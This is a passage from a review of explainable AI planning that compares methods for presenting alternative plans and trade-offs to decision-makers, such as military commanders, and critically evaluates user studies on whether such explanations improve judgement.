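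*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) presents XAI-Plan, an interface for comparing a plan with alternatives. The user selects an action in the plan, and the software lists the other actions possible at that point. When the user picks one, the planner builds a new plan around it, and a chart compares the plans on measures the user can define.

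In their example, two drivers with two trucks must deliver two packages to different places. The planner uses both trucks and finishes after 62 time units. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, and so asks for a package to go on the other truck. XAI-Plan can respond in several ways:

- It can plan again from the beginning and require the user's action somewhere in the plan. Here the planner simply swapped the packages and still used both trucks.
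- It can do the same but require the action within a certain period. The result was the same.
- It can keep the plan up to the user's action and replan from there. One truck then delivered both packages and finished after 104 units.
- It can plan the parts before and after the user's action separately, then join them.

Only the last two show the user the real trade of 42 more time units for a spare truck. The first two satisfy the request literally but miss its purpose, because "load this package on that truck" did not fully express what the user wanted.

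A planner that replans from the middle may undo the user's action and return to the original plan. If a commander asked why the vehicle doesn't take the ridge road, the planner could answer with a route that goes 200 metres up the ridge, turns round and takes the valley track. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner from returning to the point where the user intervened, but they acknowledge that the new plan can still rejoin the old one a few steps later.

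*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies this approach to systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as a draining battery. The user's question becomes a change to the planning model, the planner solves the changed model, and the explanation compares the new plan with the original.

### Suggestions that cannot work

Sometimes the commander's alternative is impossible, so there is no second plan to compare with the planner's. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a decision aid that handles this case. The aid also lets the user suggest only part of a plan, such as a few actions in a certain order.

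The example is a fire chief planning the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief wants to deploy small engines, deploy big engines, post on social media and address the press. In the planner's model, the two kinds of engine cannot go out together, and a social media post rules out a separate press statement. The software compares this model with a model of the chief's beliefs, then searches for a small correction to those beliefs that shows why the chief's plan fails. It explains only the conflict between the post and the press statement, because that is enough to rule out the plan. This assumes that the software already has an accurate model of the chief's beliefs, which would be hard to guarantee with a real commander.

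The rejected suggestion still contains information about what the chief wants. RADAR-X can use it in three ways:

- **Closest plan:** The planner keeps as much of the suggestion as possible and pays a penalty for each action it drops. In the example it keeps the small engines and the press statement. These may be the two actions the chief cares about least.
- **Conflict sets:** The software shows the chief each group of incompatible actions and asks which one to drop.
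- **Plausible sets:** The software shows the largest combinations that work, and the chief picks one.

If the user's suggestion is possible but costs more than the recommended plan, RADAR-X reports the difference in cost and lets the user insist on the suggestion. The designers did not want to rule out a costlier plan that the user might prefer for reasons not represented in the software. The difference in cost shows the loss from switching but omits whatever the user hoped to gain.

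Another approach is to tell the user what they would have to give up. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, studies missions that lack the resources to achieve every goal. If the user asks why the plan doesn't achieve goal Q, the software lists the goals the user would have to give up to achieve it. It can also calculate how much a limit would have to change to remove the conflict. In her Mars rover example, the rover cannot deliver both a rock sample and a picture of an icy area with 8 units of energy. With 9 units it can, provided the scientists give up several other observations. A commander could use a similar answer, such as "the valley track meets the deadline if the vehicle leaves ten minutes earlier."

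In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) added a language model that translates users' questions for the planning software and puts the answers into ordinary English. The software still computes the plans and conflicts. In their study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts among them. People who used the language model averaged 20.8 out of 27, and people who chose from fixed questions and got template answers averaged 20.5. The difference was not statistically significant.

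These methods only help if people ask about alternatives. In a small study of RADAR-X, 35 students picked a plan for a simple logistics problem, and then the software suggested a different one. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the software hadn't chosen their plan, and 20 asked why it chose its own plan over all others. The students had no stake in the outcome, so a commander with a favourite plan might ask about it more often. In a pilot by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to form questions. The researchers therefore had the language model suggest some, and these made up 62 percent of the questions its users asked in the main study.

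When someone asks "why this plan?" without naming an alternative, the software has to choose one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which covers agents that reason from beliefs and desires, limits the candidates to actions the agent could have taken at the same decision point. It then combines the explanations for all of them. As with the pooled gain and loss, the combined answer may include reasons that apply to different alternatives.

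### Alternatives that improve one criterion

For each criterion, the method of Sukkerd and colleagues looks for the best available plan that improves that criterion by a worthwhile amount, without relying on the user to suggest anything.

Their robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of every result and the costs. A solution, called a policy, specifies which action to take in each situation. The cost of each action is a weighted sum of criteria they call quality attributes, such as minutes of travel and expected collisions.

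To find the alternatives, the software follows these steps:

1. It finds the policy with the lowest total expected cost. This is the recommendation.
2. For each attribute *i*, it sets a target θᵢ that is better than the recommendation's value by an amount δᵢ.
3. It reduces the weight on attribute *i* to something small, leaves the other weights alone and solves the problem again. This time it accepts only policies that meet the target.
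4. It explains each policy that it finds as an alternative.

On the ammunition run, suppose δ for travel time is 10 minutes. The target is then 60 minutes, and both the ridge road and the quarry track meet it. With the earlier cost formula and *k* = 2, the ridge road costs 110 and the quarry track 115, so a search with the original weights would choose the ridge. If time counts only a tenth as much, the costs become 83 and 65.5, and the search chooses the quarry. Step 3 is meant to produce this change, because the target already secures the time saving and the search should now give up as little safety as possible.

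The method can therefore find the quarry track, which the weighted planner would not recommend at any value of *k*. For detection, no route improves on the valley track's 10 percent, so the commander would be told that 10 percent is already the lowest.

### Solving the second problem

Sukkerd and colleagues solve step 3 as a mixed-integer linear program. This kind of problem minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The main variable, *x*ₛₐ, is the expected number of times that the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. Some constraints make sure that the robot leaves the start, reaches the goal and departs from every place in between as often as it arrives. The key constraint applies the target:

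Σₛ Σₐ *x*ₛₐ *QA*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ θᵢ

Here *QA*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected amount of attribute *i* from taking action *a* once in situation *s*. If attribute *i* is travel time, the left side multiplies the minutes each action takes by how often the robot is expected to take it and adds up the results. The total cannot exceed the target.

Other variables, which can only be 0 or 1, limit the robot to one action in each situation. Without them, the program could return a policy that chooses at random. Tossing a coin between the ridge road and the valley track gives an average of 50 minutes and a 25 percent chance of detection. That average beats the quarry track on both criteria, but each trip would take either 30 or 70 minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such policies because the robot carries out its plan only once and because random policies are harder to describe.

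If δ is tiny, the search may return a route that saves only a few seconds, and the user learns nothing about the trade-off from it. If δ is large, the search may skip the most useful comparison. For example, when δ is 20 minutes, the target is 50 minutes, so the search rejects the quarry track for being 5 minutes over and returns the ridge road.

To avoid this, Sukkerd and colleagues also offer a soft target, which a policy may miss with a penalty. The policy must still be no worse than the recommendation on that attribute. In the example, the search returns the quarry track when the penalty is 3 cost units for each minute over 50. Above 3.5, it returns the ridge road. Below about 2.6, it returns the valley track itself, because the published constraint allows the alternative to equal the recommendation. Sukkerd and colleagues also allow a penalty that grows with the square of the overrun.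 This is easier to set, since the search returns the quarry track at any coefficient from about 0.10 to 0.70. They say that choosing the target and the penalty can be difficult, and they leave open how to do it.

### From the full explanation to two values

Garlan gives an example of a finished explanation, in which a robot compares its chosen path with an alternative. The chosen path takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive to people in the building. The alternative would take 4 minutes, but it would raise the expected collisions to 0.4 and be very intrusive.

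A gain and loss summary would report only the larger of the chosen path's two gains, fewer collisions and less intrusion. It also usually covers only one alternative, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues produce up to one for each attribute. Their experiment used three attributes, so participants saw between one and three alternatives. If a planner shows just one, someone has to decide whether the commander hears about the faster plan or the one that saves fuel.

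Garlan also describes later work that lets users add their own alternatives. A user's "why not?" question becomes another constraint on the same planner, and further questions can add more. For instance, the user could require the robot to wait until somebody moves an obstacle. The planner then explains the consequences and trade-offs in the same terms as before. Garlan names drone reconnaissance in hostile territory as one possible application.

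### A small, varied set

Searching for trade-offs between criteria cannot reveal a difference that no criterion measures. Modelling to generate alternatives is a family of methods from operations research that addresses this. It looks for plans that are nearly as good as the best one but different in substance. Bergup and colleagues set out the usual form. The planner first finds the lowest possible cost, *f*\*. It then minimises something else, subject to the condition:

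*f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε) *f*\*

The slack, ε, is how much extra cost is acceptable. The "something else" is a weighted sum of features of the plan, such as how much of each road it uses. The planner changes the weights to push these features to their extremes and gets a different plan each time.

At *k* = 2, the valley track costs 90, the river road 105, the ridge road 110 and the quarry track 115. With 10 percent slack, only the valley track qualifies. With 20 percent slack, the river road also qualifies. This looks like a poor result because the river road is worse than the valley track on both criteria, while the two excluded routes are not.

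But if the valley track runs through a village that wants the army kept away, the river road might be the alternative the commander needs, even though it is worse by 5 minutes and 5 percentage points. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a study of electrical grids, argues for offering near-optimal options because decision-makers may prefer some solutions for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political favour. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues would never show the river road because it considers only Pareto-optimal alternatives.

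Choosing which differences to look for is difficult. Alternatives that differ only in road surface don't help a commander worried about villages. Bergup and colleagues first interviewed people affected by a decision about a German university campus's future energy supply, then varied the parts of the plan that most affected those people's objectives. This produced 691 alternatives, too many to compare one by one, so the researchers scored them using weights from a second round of interviews. In an earlier study of the same campus, participants had found a large set of alternatives hard to interpret.

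It is also hard to guarantee that no important alternative is missing. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) criticises many of these methods on this point because they produce only a handful of alternatives. Its own method maps the whole set of designs within 10 percent of the lowest cost, which is possible because any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Routes can't be mixed this way, since the midpoint between a ridge road and a valley track may be a cliff. A mission planner would have to search for separate routes instead, for example by penalising roads that its earlier alternatives used.

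A simpler way to get variety is to take the best plan on each criterion. On the ammunition run, this gives the ridge road for time and the valley track for detection. It needs only one ordinary search per criterion, and the results are enough to calculate the largest pooled loss, which minimax regret uses. But it finds extremes and misses compromises like the quarry track. If the map had a main road that took 25 minutes with a 95 percent chance of detection, this method would choose it as the fastest alternative, and almost any recommendation would look sensible in comparison.

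A planner can also generate many plans and group them. In the work that Garlan presents, Wohlrab sorts a robot's possible policies into types such as "the balanced", "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant". One plan from each group would make a short, fairly varied set to compare.

### Plans that score alike but behave differently

A related problem with learned policies is that their scores may not show important differences in behavior. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) use a simulated submarine that trades the value of treasure against travel time. They placed the treasures so that policies with nearly the same scores could send it in opposite directions. They point out that if it were a naval vessel, one side might be a particular country's waters and the other might be international waters with a higher hidden risk.

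The software records 50 runs of each policy and converts the movements into a numerical description of behaviour. It then flags pairs of policies that score similarly but behave differently. It cannot determine whether a difference matters, so a person has to look at the flagged pairs.

A planner that filters its alternatives by a minimum difference like δ removes plans whose scores are close to the recommendation's, on the assumption that they are almost the same plan. Some of them may be very different. A planner that also compared routes could keep those, and show the commander that an alternative scores about the same but passes through different territory.

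*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains a learned policy by removing part of its behaviour. The software divides recordings of a simulated robot into short segments and groups similar ones, such as long leaps or short strides. It then leaves out each group in turn, trains a new policy on the rest, and measures how performance changes on each objective. If removing the leaps saves energy but slows the robot, the leaps are part of how the robot trades energy for speed. This resembles forbidding Rover0's action, except that the software removes a whole pattern of behaviour and has to retrain the policy to see the effect. *TREX* cautions that if performance falls on every objective, the cause may be poor training data rather than the importance of the missing behaviour.

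### Weak alternatives that flatter the recommendation

The same caution applies to any comparison set, since a poorly planned alternative can make the recommendation look good. In one example, Borgo and colleagues changed their delivery problem so that the second driver starts far from the trucks. The user again wants one truck to carry both packages. When XAI-Plan keeps everything before the user's action and replans the rest, the second driver still walks to the trucks, although the first driver could do the whole job, and the plan takes 186 time units. When XAI-Plan also replans the steps before that action, the first driver sets off at once and finishes after 104.

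The paper doesn't give a time for this version of the two-truck plan, but adding the walk to the original schedule makes it about 124. An explanation based on this badly built alternative would therefore persuade the user that their idea is 62 units slower than the original plan, when a proper version is 20 units faster.

The choice of comparison can cause the same problem for single actions. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) score each of a robot's possible actions by how far its value exceeds the lowest value available at that point. When higher values are better, this compares each action with the worst one, so a single disastrous option, such as driving into a dead end, raises the score of every other action.

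Nobody has to intend any of this. A planner puts its effort into the recommendation, and a forced or leftover alternative easily gets less. Some precautions follow from the examples:

- The planner should optimise the alternative as thoroughly as the recommendation, including the steps before the point that the user questioned.
- If an alternative is worse on every criterion, the planner should say so and give its reason for showing it, such as "avoids the village".
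- The summary should say who or what chose the alternative. "The fastest route" and "the route you asked about" tell the commander different things about how hard the planner looked.

### Computing cost and coverage

The three approaches have different strengths:

| Source of the alternative | Computing cost | What it covers | How it can flatter the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander names it | One new plan per question, more if the suggestion is impossible | Only what the commander thinks to ask | The planner carries out the suggestion badly |
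| The planner improves each criterion | One constrained search per criterion | Trade-offs between measured criteria | A large δ skips close rivals and finds extreme ones |
| The planner generates a varied set | One search per alternative, possibly hundreds | Some differences that no criterion measures | The set includes plans that are worse on everything |

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle for planning before a mission. For the fire chief's four actions, RADAR-X took about 51 seconds to explain why the suggestion failed and about 30 seconds to find the conflict sets or the plausible sets. The designers considered this acceptable because the people involved usually deliberate over such decisions. The time could grow too long for a commander replanning under fire, however, because the software searches through subsets of the suggested actions. Going from four actions to ten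 raises the number of subsets from 16 to 1,024.

A planner could combine these approaches by searching in advance for one trade-off per criterion, adding one or two plans that involve different actions on the ground, and leaving time for the commander to suggest another. The gain and loss summary would then cover the most important alternative, and the commander could ask to see the others.

All of these methods can still miss a good plan if the commander's own instructions exclude it. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) constructs test problems in which a plan outside the person's stated conditions beats the best permitted plan by a set margin, judged by the person's own preferences. The excluded plan must also gain more on one preference than it loses on another. A commander who asks for the ammunition within the hour excludes the valley track. With *k* at 2,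 a planner that obeys will recommend the ridge road and compare it only with the quarry track. It would be more useful if it also mentioned that the valley track would take ten minutes longer than the deadline allows but cut the chance of detection from 40 percent to 10.

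## Experiments on whether people judge plans better when they see the trade-offs

In the strongest experiment so far, people who saw the gains and losses of a robot's plan made less than half as many mistakes about whether it suited their priorities. But the explanation they saw listed every difference between the plan and up to three alternatives, not just one gain and one loss. Other experiments tested plots of several plans, a display of one route's scores, and short written reasons. Apart from four ship's officers, the participants were volunteers, students or online workers, and nobody was choosing a plan for a real mission.

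### Judging whether a robot's plan fits given priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They recruited 106 people and excluded 7 who failed checks on whether they understood the task. That left 49 in the control group and 50 who received explanations.

Participants supervised a robot delivering a package inside a building. Each received a list of prices representing their priorities, such as $1 per second of travel, with other prices for collisions and intruding on people. They then looked at three maps, each showing the robot's proposed route, and said whether that route was the best one available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities and a better route existed.

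Both groups saw the proposed route and its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternative routes, with a statement of what the robot would gain and lose by taking each one. The researchers analysed the resulting 297 judgements with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and allowed for some people being better at the task and some questions being harder.

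The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. That overstates the effect, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone who is right 68 percent of the time has odds of 68 to 32, or about 2.1. Multiplying those odds by 3.8 gives about 8.1, which corresponds to being right 89 percent of the time.

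The published coefficients allow the same conversion for every condition:

log odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 (with an explanation) − 1.01 (if a better route existed)

If *L* is the result, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*). For a typical participant and a typical question, this gives:

| | The robot's route was the best | A better route existed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 44% |
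| Explanation | 89% | 75% |

The explanations made a correct answer about 1.3 times as likely when the robot's route was the best and about 1.7 times as likely when it was not. With explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer was 89 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the confidence interval gives ranges of 81 to 94 percent and 61 to 85 percent. Even the low end of each range would be a useful improvement.

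The table also shows that the control group could tell little from a single route's figures about whether it was the best. They called the route the best 68 percent of the time when it was and 56 percent of the time when it was not. With explanations, those rates were 89 and 25 percent.

The explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, from about 2.8 to 3.25 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.74). To measure whether people were confident when they were right, the researchers combined confidence and correctness into one score. Participants gained points equal to their confidence rating for a correct answer and lost the same number for a wrong one. When a better route existed, the model's estimated average score was −0.24 for the control group and +1.48 for the explanation group. The control group was as confident in these scenarios as in the others, even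 though most of its answers were wrong.

### What the robot experiment leaves open

This is good evidence that people judge a plan better when they can see what else was possible. It is weaker evidence for any particular way of presenting the alternatives, because the control group saw none. Participants had a price list, could use a calculator, and had to work out the total cost of the robot's route as a check on their understanding, so anyone who saw an alternative's gains and losses could price those and see which route was cheaper. A plain table of the same routes might have worked as well as the sentences.

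The prices also made the task easier than a commander's. Few commanders could say how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one percentage point of detection risk, and any who could would be able to give the planner that number directly.

A summary limited to two values could have led some of these participants to reject a good route. Suppose that, at a participant's prices, the robot's route saves $50 in collisions and $20 in intrusion compared with an alternative, but costs $60 more in travel time. The summary would leave out the $20 saving, so the participant would wrongly conclude that the alternative was better by $10.

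The full explanations also could not confirm that the robot's route was the best. An alternative that was cheaper at the participant's prices proved that it was not, but a better route could exist even if none of the alternatives was cheaper, because the robot had searched for them using mostly its own priorities. That may be one reason why people who had explanations still missed about a quarter of the unsuitable routes.

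### Choosing among one, four or eight plans

Two experiments funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked how many plans an interface should display. In the first, which Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) presented at a 2018 conference, participants worked through a series of tasks with eight possible plans for each. They tried to score as many points as possible in a limited time. The plans differed in points, time, fuel and chance of detection. The researchers compared four displays:

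- the one plan with the most points
- the four plans with the most points
- four plans that were each the best on one criterion
- all eight plans

The display with a single plan was significantly less effective than the other three, both in participants' results and in their opinions. None of the other three was clearly the best, and showing the best plan on each criterion did about as well as showing the four plans with the most points. The experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference, because participants could look up the figures for all eight plans in every condition and take as long as they liked.

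Twelve employees of a US Air Force base then did a harder version with a limit of 30 seconds per choice. This time, one of two software agents also recommended a plan. Agent A ranked the plans on all four criteria, while Agent B ignored the chance of detection, and the participants knew about this difference. Each participant used both agents with displays of one, four and eight plans.

The display was a plot with a vertical scale for each criterion and a line for each plan. Perelman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people compared plans faster on a plot like this than on a chart or matrix.

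Each trial lasted 480 simulated minutes, enough for about 15 choices. A plan used up its own travel time and earned its points unless a random draw led to detection. Missing the 30-second limit cost 25 simulated minutes. The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score | With Agent B, lower with one plan than with four. No significant difference between four and eight. |
| Response time | Fastest with four plans, about 3 seconds slower with eight, slowest with one |
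| Detections | With Agent A, more with eight plans than with one or four |
| Workload rating | Higher with one plan than with four or eight |

The two experiments fairly consistently support showing several plans, but the second was small, with only twelve participants. Its difference in scores was large (about 1.35 standard deviations) but only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .05). The researchers doubted that 3 seconds would matter in practice. Seven participants preferred four plans, four preferred eight, and one preferred four with Agent A and eight with Agent B.

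The detection result surprised the researchers, who had expected more detections with Agent B because it ignored that risk. They suggest that participants compensated for this weakness because they had been warned about it, and that the plot of eight plans was cluttered. If the first suggestion is right, telling people in one sentence what a planner leaves out could be as useful as giving them another figure about what it measures. This experiment can't confirm that because every participant got the warning.

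### Why one plan did badly, and what people asked for

Neither experiment included a gain and loss summary, so the poor result for a single plan isn't direct evidence against such a summary. In the single-plan condition, participants saw one plan and the agent's recommendation, then had to hover over the screen to learn about the other seven. This was slow and probably explains much of the extra time and workload. A summary would have told them something about an alternative straight away. The researchers also thought a single plan might do better if people were busier or had even less time.

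The scoring rules show how a summary with only two figures can leave out too much. In one of the experimenters' examples, plan A offers 25 points, takes 16 minutes and has a 50 percent chance of detection. Plan B offers 10 points, takes 5 minutes and has a 17 percent chance. With the criteria scaled by their usual ranges, a summary recommending A over B would read "15 more points, 33 percentage points more likely to be detected," which omits the 11 extra minutes that A takes.

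B is the better choice for maximising the score, because time was limited in this task and B earns about 1.7 points per minute against 0.8 for A. But the summary leaves out the 11-minute difference between them. From the figures it does give, a reader could work out that A earns more on average, 12.5 points against 8.3.

Participants knew which criteria each agent considered, but many also asked for the relative weights and any thresholds the agent applied. Several thought Agent A gave fuel too much weight. Participants had often picked a plan themselves, compared it with the recommendation and tried to guess why the two differed. With a summary of the largest gain and loss, they would still have had to guess the weights.

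In extra trials without a time limit, participants could switch between the displays. They chose the four-plan display more often with Agent A and the eight-plan display more often with Agent B, presumably because they wanted to check more options when the agent's reasoning was incomplete. Nine of the twelve participants liked being able to switch. A short summary with a way to open the full comparison would offer a similar choice.

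### Working out what a route planner prioritised

Understanding a planner's priorities is a different skill from choosing a good plan, and the trial of the Army's Comparator Display tested only that. Perelman and colleagues recruited ten civilian employees of the Army Research Laboratory. Each saw a map with signal jammers, possible roadside bombs and one route for a robotic vehicle, and had to say what the planner had used to choose the route:

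- ease of movement
- electromagnetic threats
- kinetic threats
- all threats together

Participants did this 44 times with only the map, then another 44 times with the Comparator Display beside it. The display compared the route's scores for mobility, signal quality and avoidance of bombs with the shortest route's. Performance improved by 15.89 percent on average (*p* = .002). Nine of the ten participants improved, one of them by 43.49 percent.

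These are probably relative changes, not percentage points. No whole number of extra correct answers out of 44 equals 43.49 percentage points, whereas going from 23 correct answers to 33 is a 43.5 percent improvement. If the changes are relative, a participant who got 23 right from the map alone would typically have got three or four more right with the display. The wider project's goal was a 25 percent improvement in crews' understanding.

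Practice may account for some of the gain. Everyone answered the same 44 questions twice, first without the display and then with it. The researchers shuffled the questions within each half, but this didn't rule out practice effects because the display always came second. Participants had also just finished 25 trials of another task with the same vehicle's routes. If half of them had started with the display, the researchers could have separated its effect from practice.

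The display in this trial resembled a gain and loss summary in that it compared a route with a single alternative, the shortest route. But participants never saw that alternative on the map and never had to decide whether the planner's choice was a good one. Someone could correctly work out that the planner was avoiding bombs without knowing whether the detour was worthwhile.

Showing only two values would also have made one of the four answers hard to identify. A planner that avoids all threats may do much better than the shortest route on bombs and slightly less well on jammers. Of these two threats, a summary would report only bombs, just as it would for a planner that considered bombs alone. The display showed both scores, which made it possible to tell these planners apart.

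### Short explanations and the reasons they leave out

A two-value summary is attractive mainly because it is short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* measures how much a contrastive question can shorten an explanation, although its explanations list goals and beliefs rather than amounts gained or lost. In one example, an office robot takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, but two are enough to answer why it took its own card instead of a colleague's.

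The study repeated this comparison on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. This matters for mission planning, where the full reasoning behind a plan could be extremely long.

The human part of the study analysed answers from 104 adults recruited online. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions.

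Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. The wording of the explanations, given in the study's supplementary material, suggests why. In one scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive one compares this action with charging straight away, and gives only the reason that the drone was not at the station yet. It omits the low battery because that is a reason for both actions, even though it is what most people would want to know.

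A gain and loss summary has the same limitation. If the valley track and the ridge road both avoid a minefield, the summary leaves out the minefield because the two routes do not differ on it. A commander wondering why the vehicle can't go straight across the fields would not find the reason there.

The contrastive explanations produced more trust than the full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

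The higher trust does not show that participants' judgement improved. The systems behaved sensibly in the scenarios, so the study could not test whether an explanation helps people notice a bad decision. Participants also rated their own understanding instead of answering questions that tested it. Those ratings were significantly higher for contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios (*p* = .041). If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

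The analysis also excluded 57 of the 161 respondents. Thirty had failed attention checks, which is a routine reason for exclusion. The other 27 had given inconsistent answers about trust, and excluding them is more of a concern because trust is one of the study's main outcomes.

### Ship's officers who saw only the gain

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that state a recommendation's largest gain but not its largest loss. Their software recommends how a ship should avoid a collision. It adds up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and departures from the planned speed and course. To explain a recommendation, it compares the manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the cost that the manoeuvre reduces most, and describes that advantage in terms an officer would use, such as how close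 the ship would come to another vessel.

The software makes this comparison twice, once with the original route and once with a different manoeuvre, such as slowing down or turning to port. Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept each proposed manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, where two ships were approaching head-on.

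Those three officers wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. A better account of the planner's trade-offs probably wouldn't have changed their minds, because the simulation didn't include the conversation their option depended on. Their position is similar to that of the commander who has spoken to the patrol above the ridge road.

The officers rated the explanations useful for understanding the software but were less sure they gave enough information to make a decision. The researchers suggest this was because the officers missed their usual chart and radar tools. Another reason could be that the explanations did not state any loss, although the study did not test that. Opinions on workload depended on the encounter. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple case because the path on the map was clear enough, while another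 thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One also thought slowing down was a poor comparison, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

The study had only four officers and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the explanations improved any decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty. The study is more useful for finding problems with the design than for estimating its benefit.

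### Telling a worthwhile trade from a worthless one

A small user study in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* comes closest to testing the judgement a commander would make from a summary of gains and losses. Twenty students read about a traveller's priorities and saw two travel plans. Plan A met the traveller's stated conditions, while Plan B broke one of them but had a compensating benefit, such as a much lower price in exchange for a lower rating. A one-line summary described the change to the conditions that would allow Plan B.

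In half of the cases, the compensation was something the traveller cared about. In the other half it was a decoy, an improvement that the description listed as unimportant to the traveller. Participants chose Plan B in 42 of 60 cases (70 percent) when the compensation was valuable, and in 11 of 60 (18 percent) when it was a decoy. They could clearly tell a worthwhile trade from a worthless one, at least when judging plans for someone else's holiday.

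All the participants saw the summary and both plans, so the study does not show that the summary helped. The researchers did not need a group without the summary, because they wanted to check whether people agreed with their simulated traveller. The larger trial by Fouilhé and colleagues has a similar limitation here, since both of its groups could ask for explanations.

The students had the same written priorities and the same plans, yet 30 percent of their choices went against a trade the researchers had designed to be worthwhile, and they split five to five on one decoy. A reader can't tell from a description such as "cares about price" how much worse a hotel may be for each dollar saved. Two officers who read the same gain and loss could likewise reasonably reach different decisions, even if they agreed on what mattered.

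### The cost in time and effort

People take longer when they see alternatives, and how much longer matters for a commander. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), 48 people saw an AI agent's output with or without the alternatives to it. Those who saw the alternatives gave less weight to the agent's output when it was extreme, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range of alternatives.

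They also spent much longer on the interface (an effect size of 0.96, the largest in the study) and reported that the task was more demanding. There was some evidence that part of the extra effort went into understanding the problem, but it was weaker than the evidence for added difficulty. There was no clear evidence that participants became less certain of their answers. The study estimated only a 74 percent probability that alternatives widened the range of values they considered plausible, and the effect was very small.

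This seems to conflict with the Air Force experiment, where people decided faster with four plans than with one. The results probably differ because participants in the Air Force task who had one plan on the screen went looking for the others. Showing alternatives saves work for people who would search for them anyway, but adds work for people who would otherwise accept a single answer without checking.

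A gain and loss summary is meant to provide some of the benefit while showing the commander fewer differences. Whether it does depends on how much of the improvement in the robot experiment came from seeing any alternative and how much came from seeing every difference. None of these experiments separated the two effects.

### What a trial of the two-value summary would need

None of these experiments gave people one gain and one loss without also giving them most of the other figures. A direct test could reuse the robot delivery task or the Air Force task with four groups:

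| Group | What participants see with the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The recommended plan's own figures |
| 2 | The same, plus the largest gain and largest loss against a named alternative |
| 3 | The same, plus every difference from that alternative |
| 4 | The same as group 3, plus the planner's weights |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether the short summary helps. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what people lose when the planner leaves out the smaller differences. Group 4 would test whether the weights the Air Force participants asked for improve judgement or only satisfy curiosity.

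The choice of scenarios could decide the result. Suppose people with the short summary are right 90 percent of the time when its two figures point to the better plan, but only 20 percent of the time when the unreported differences reverse the answer. They will be right 83 percent of the time overall if one scenario in ten is of the second kind, but only 62 percent if four in ten are. The researchers would therefore need to report results for the two kinds of scenario separately and estimate how often each occurs in real planning.

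Such a trial would also have to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose people recognise an unsuitable plan 75 percent of the time with the full list of differences, as in the robot experiment, and 65 percent of the time with the short summary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, a trial would need roughly 330 judgements of unsuitable plans in each group, and more if each person makes several. Sukkerd and colleagues had about 75 in each group, which was enough to compare an explanation with none but would be too few to compare two good explanations.

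Participants should include people who plan missions, and some should work under time pressure, which is the main reason to prefer two values to a full table. People with unlimited time and a calculator can make good use of every difference they see. A commander with 30 seconds might do better with two values than with twelve, but existing experiments give no direct evidence either way.

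## Experiments on when people accept or overrule a planner

In most experiments, people made better decisions when a planner explained its recommendations, but they still accepted many bad recommendations. Explanations helped most when people already had a fact that could show the planner was wrong. Researchers tested stated reasons, forecasts, confidence labels and coloured warnings, but none tested a summary of one gain and one loss. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, though one experiment used airline pilots.

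### Why agreement rates mislead

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations from a planner that is right 60 times:

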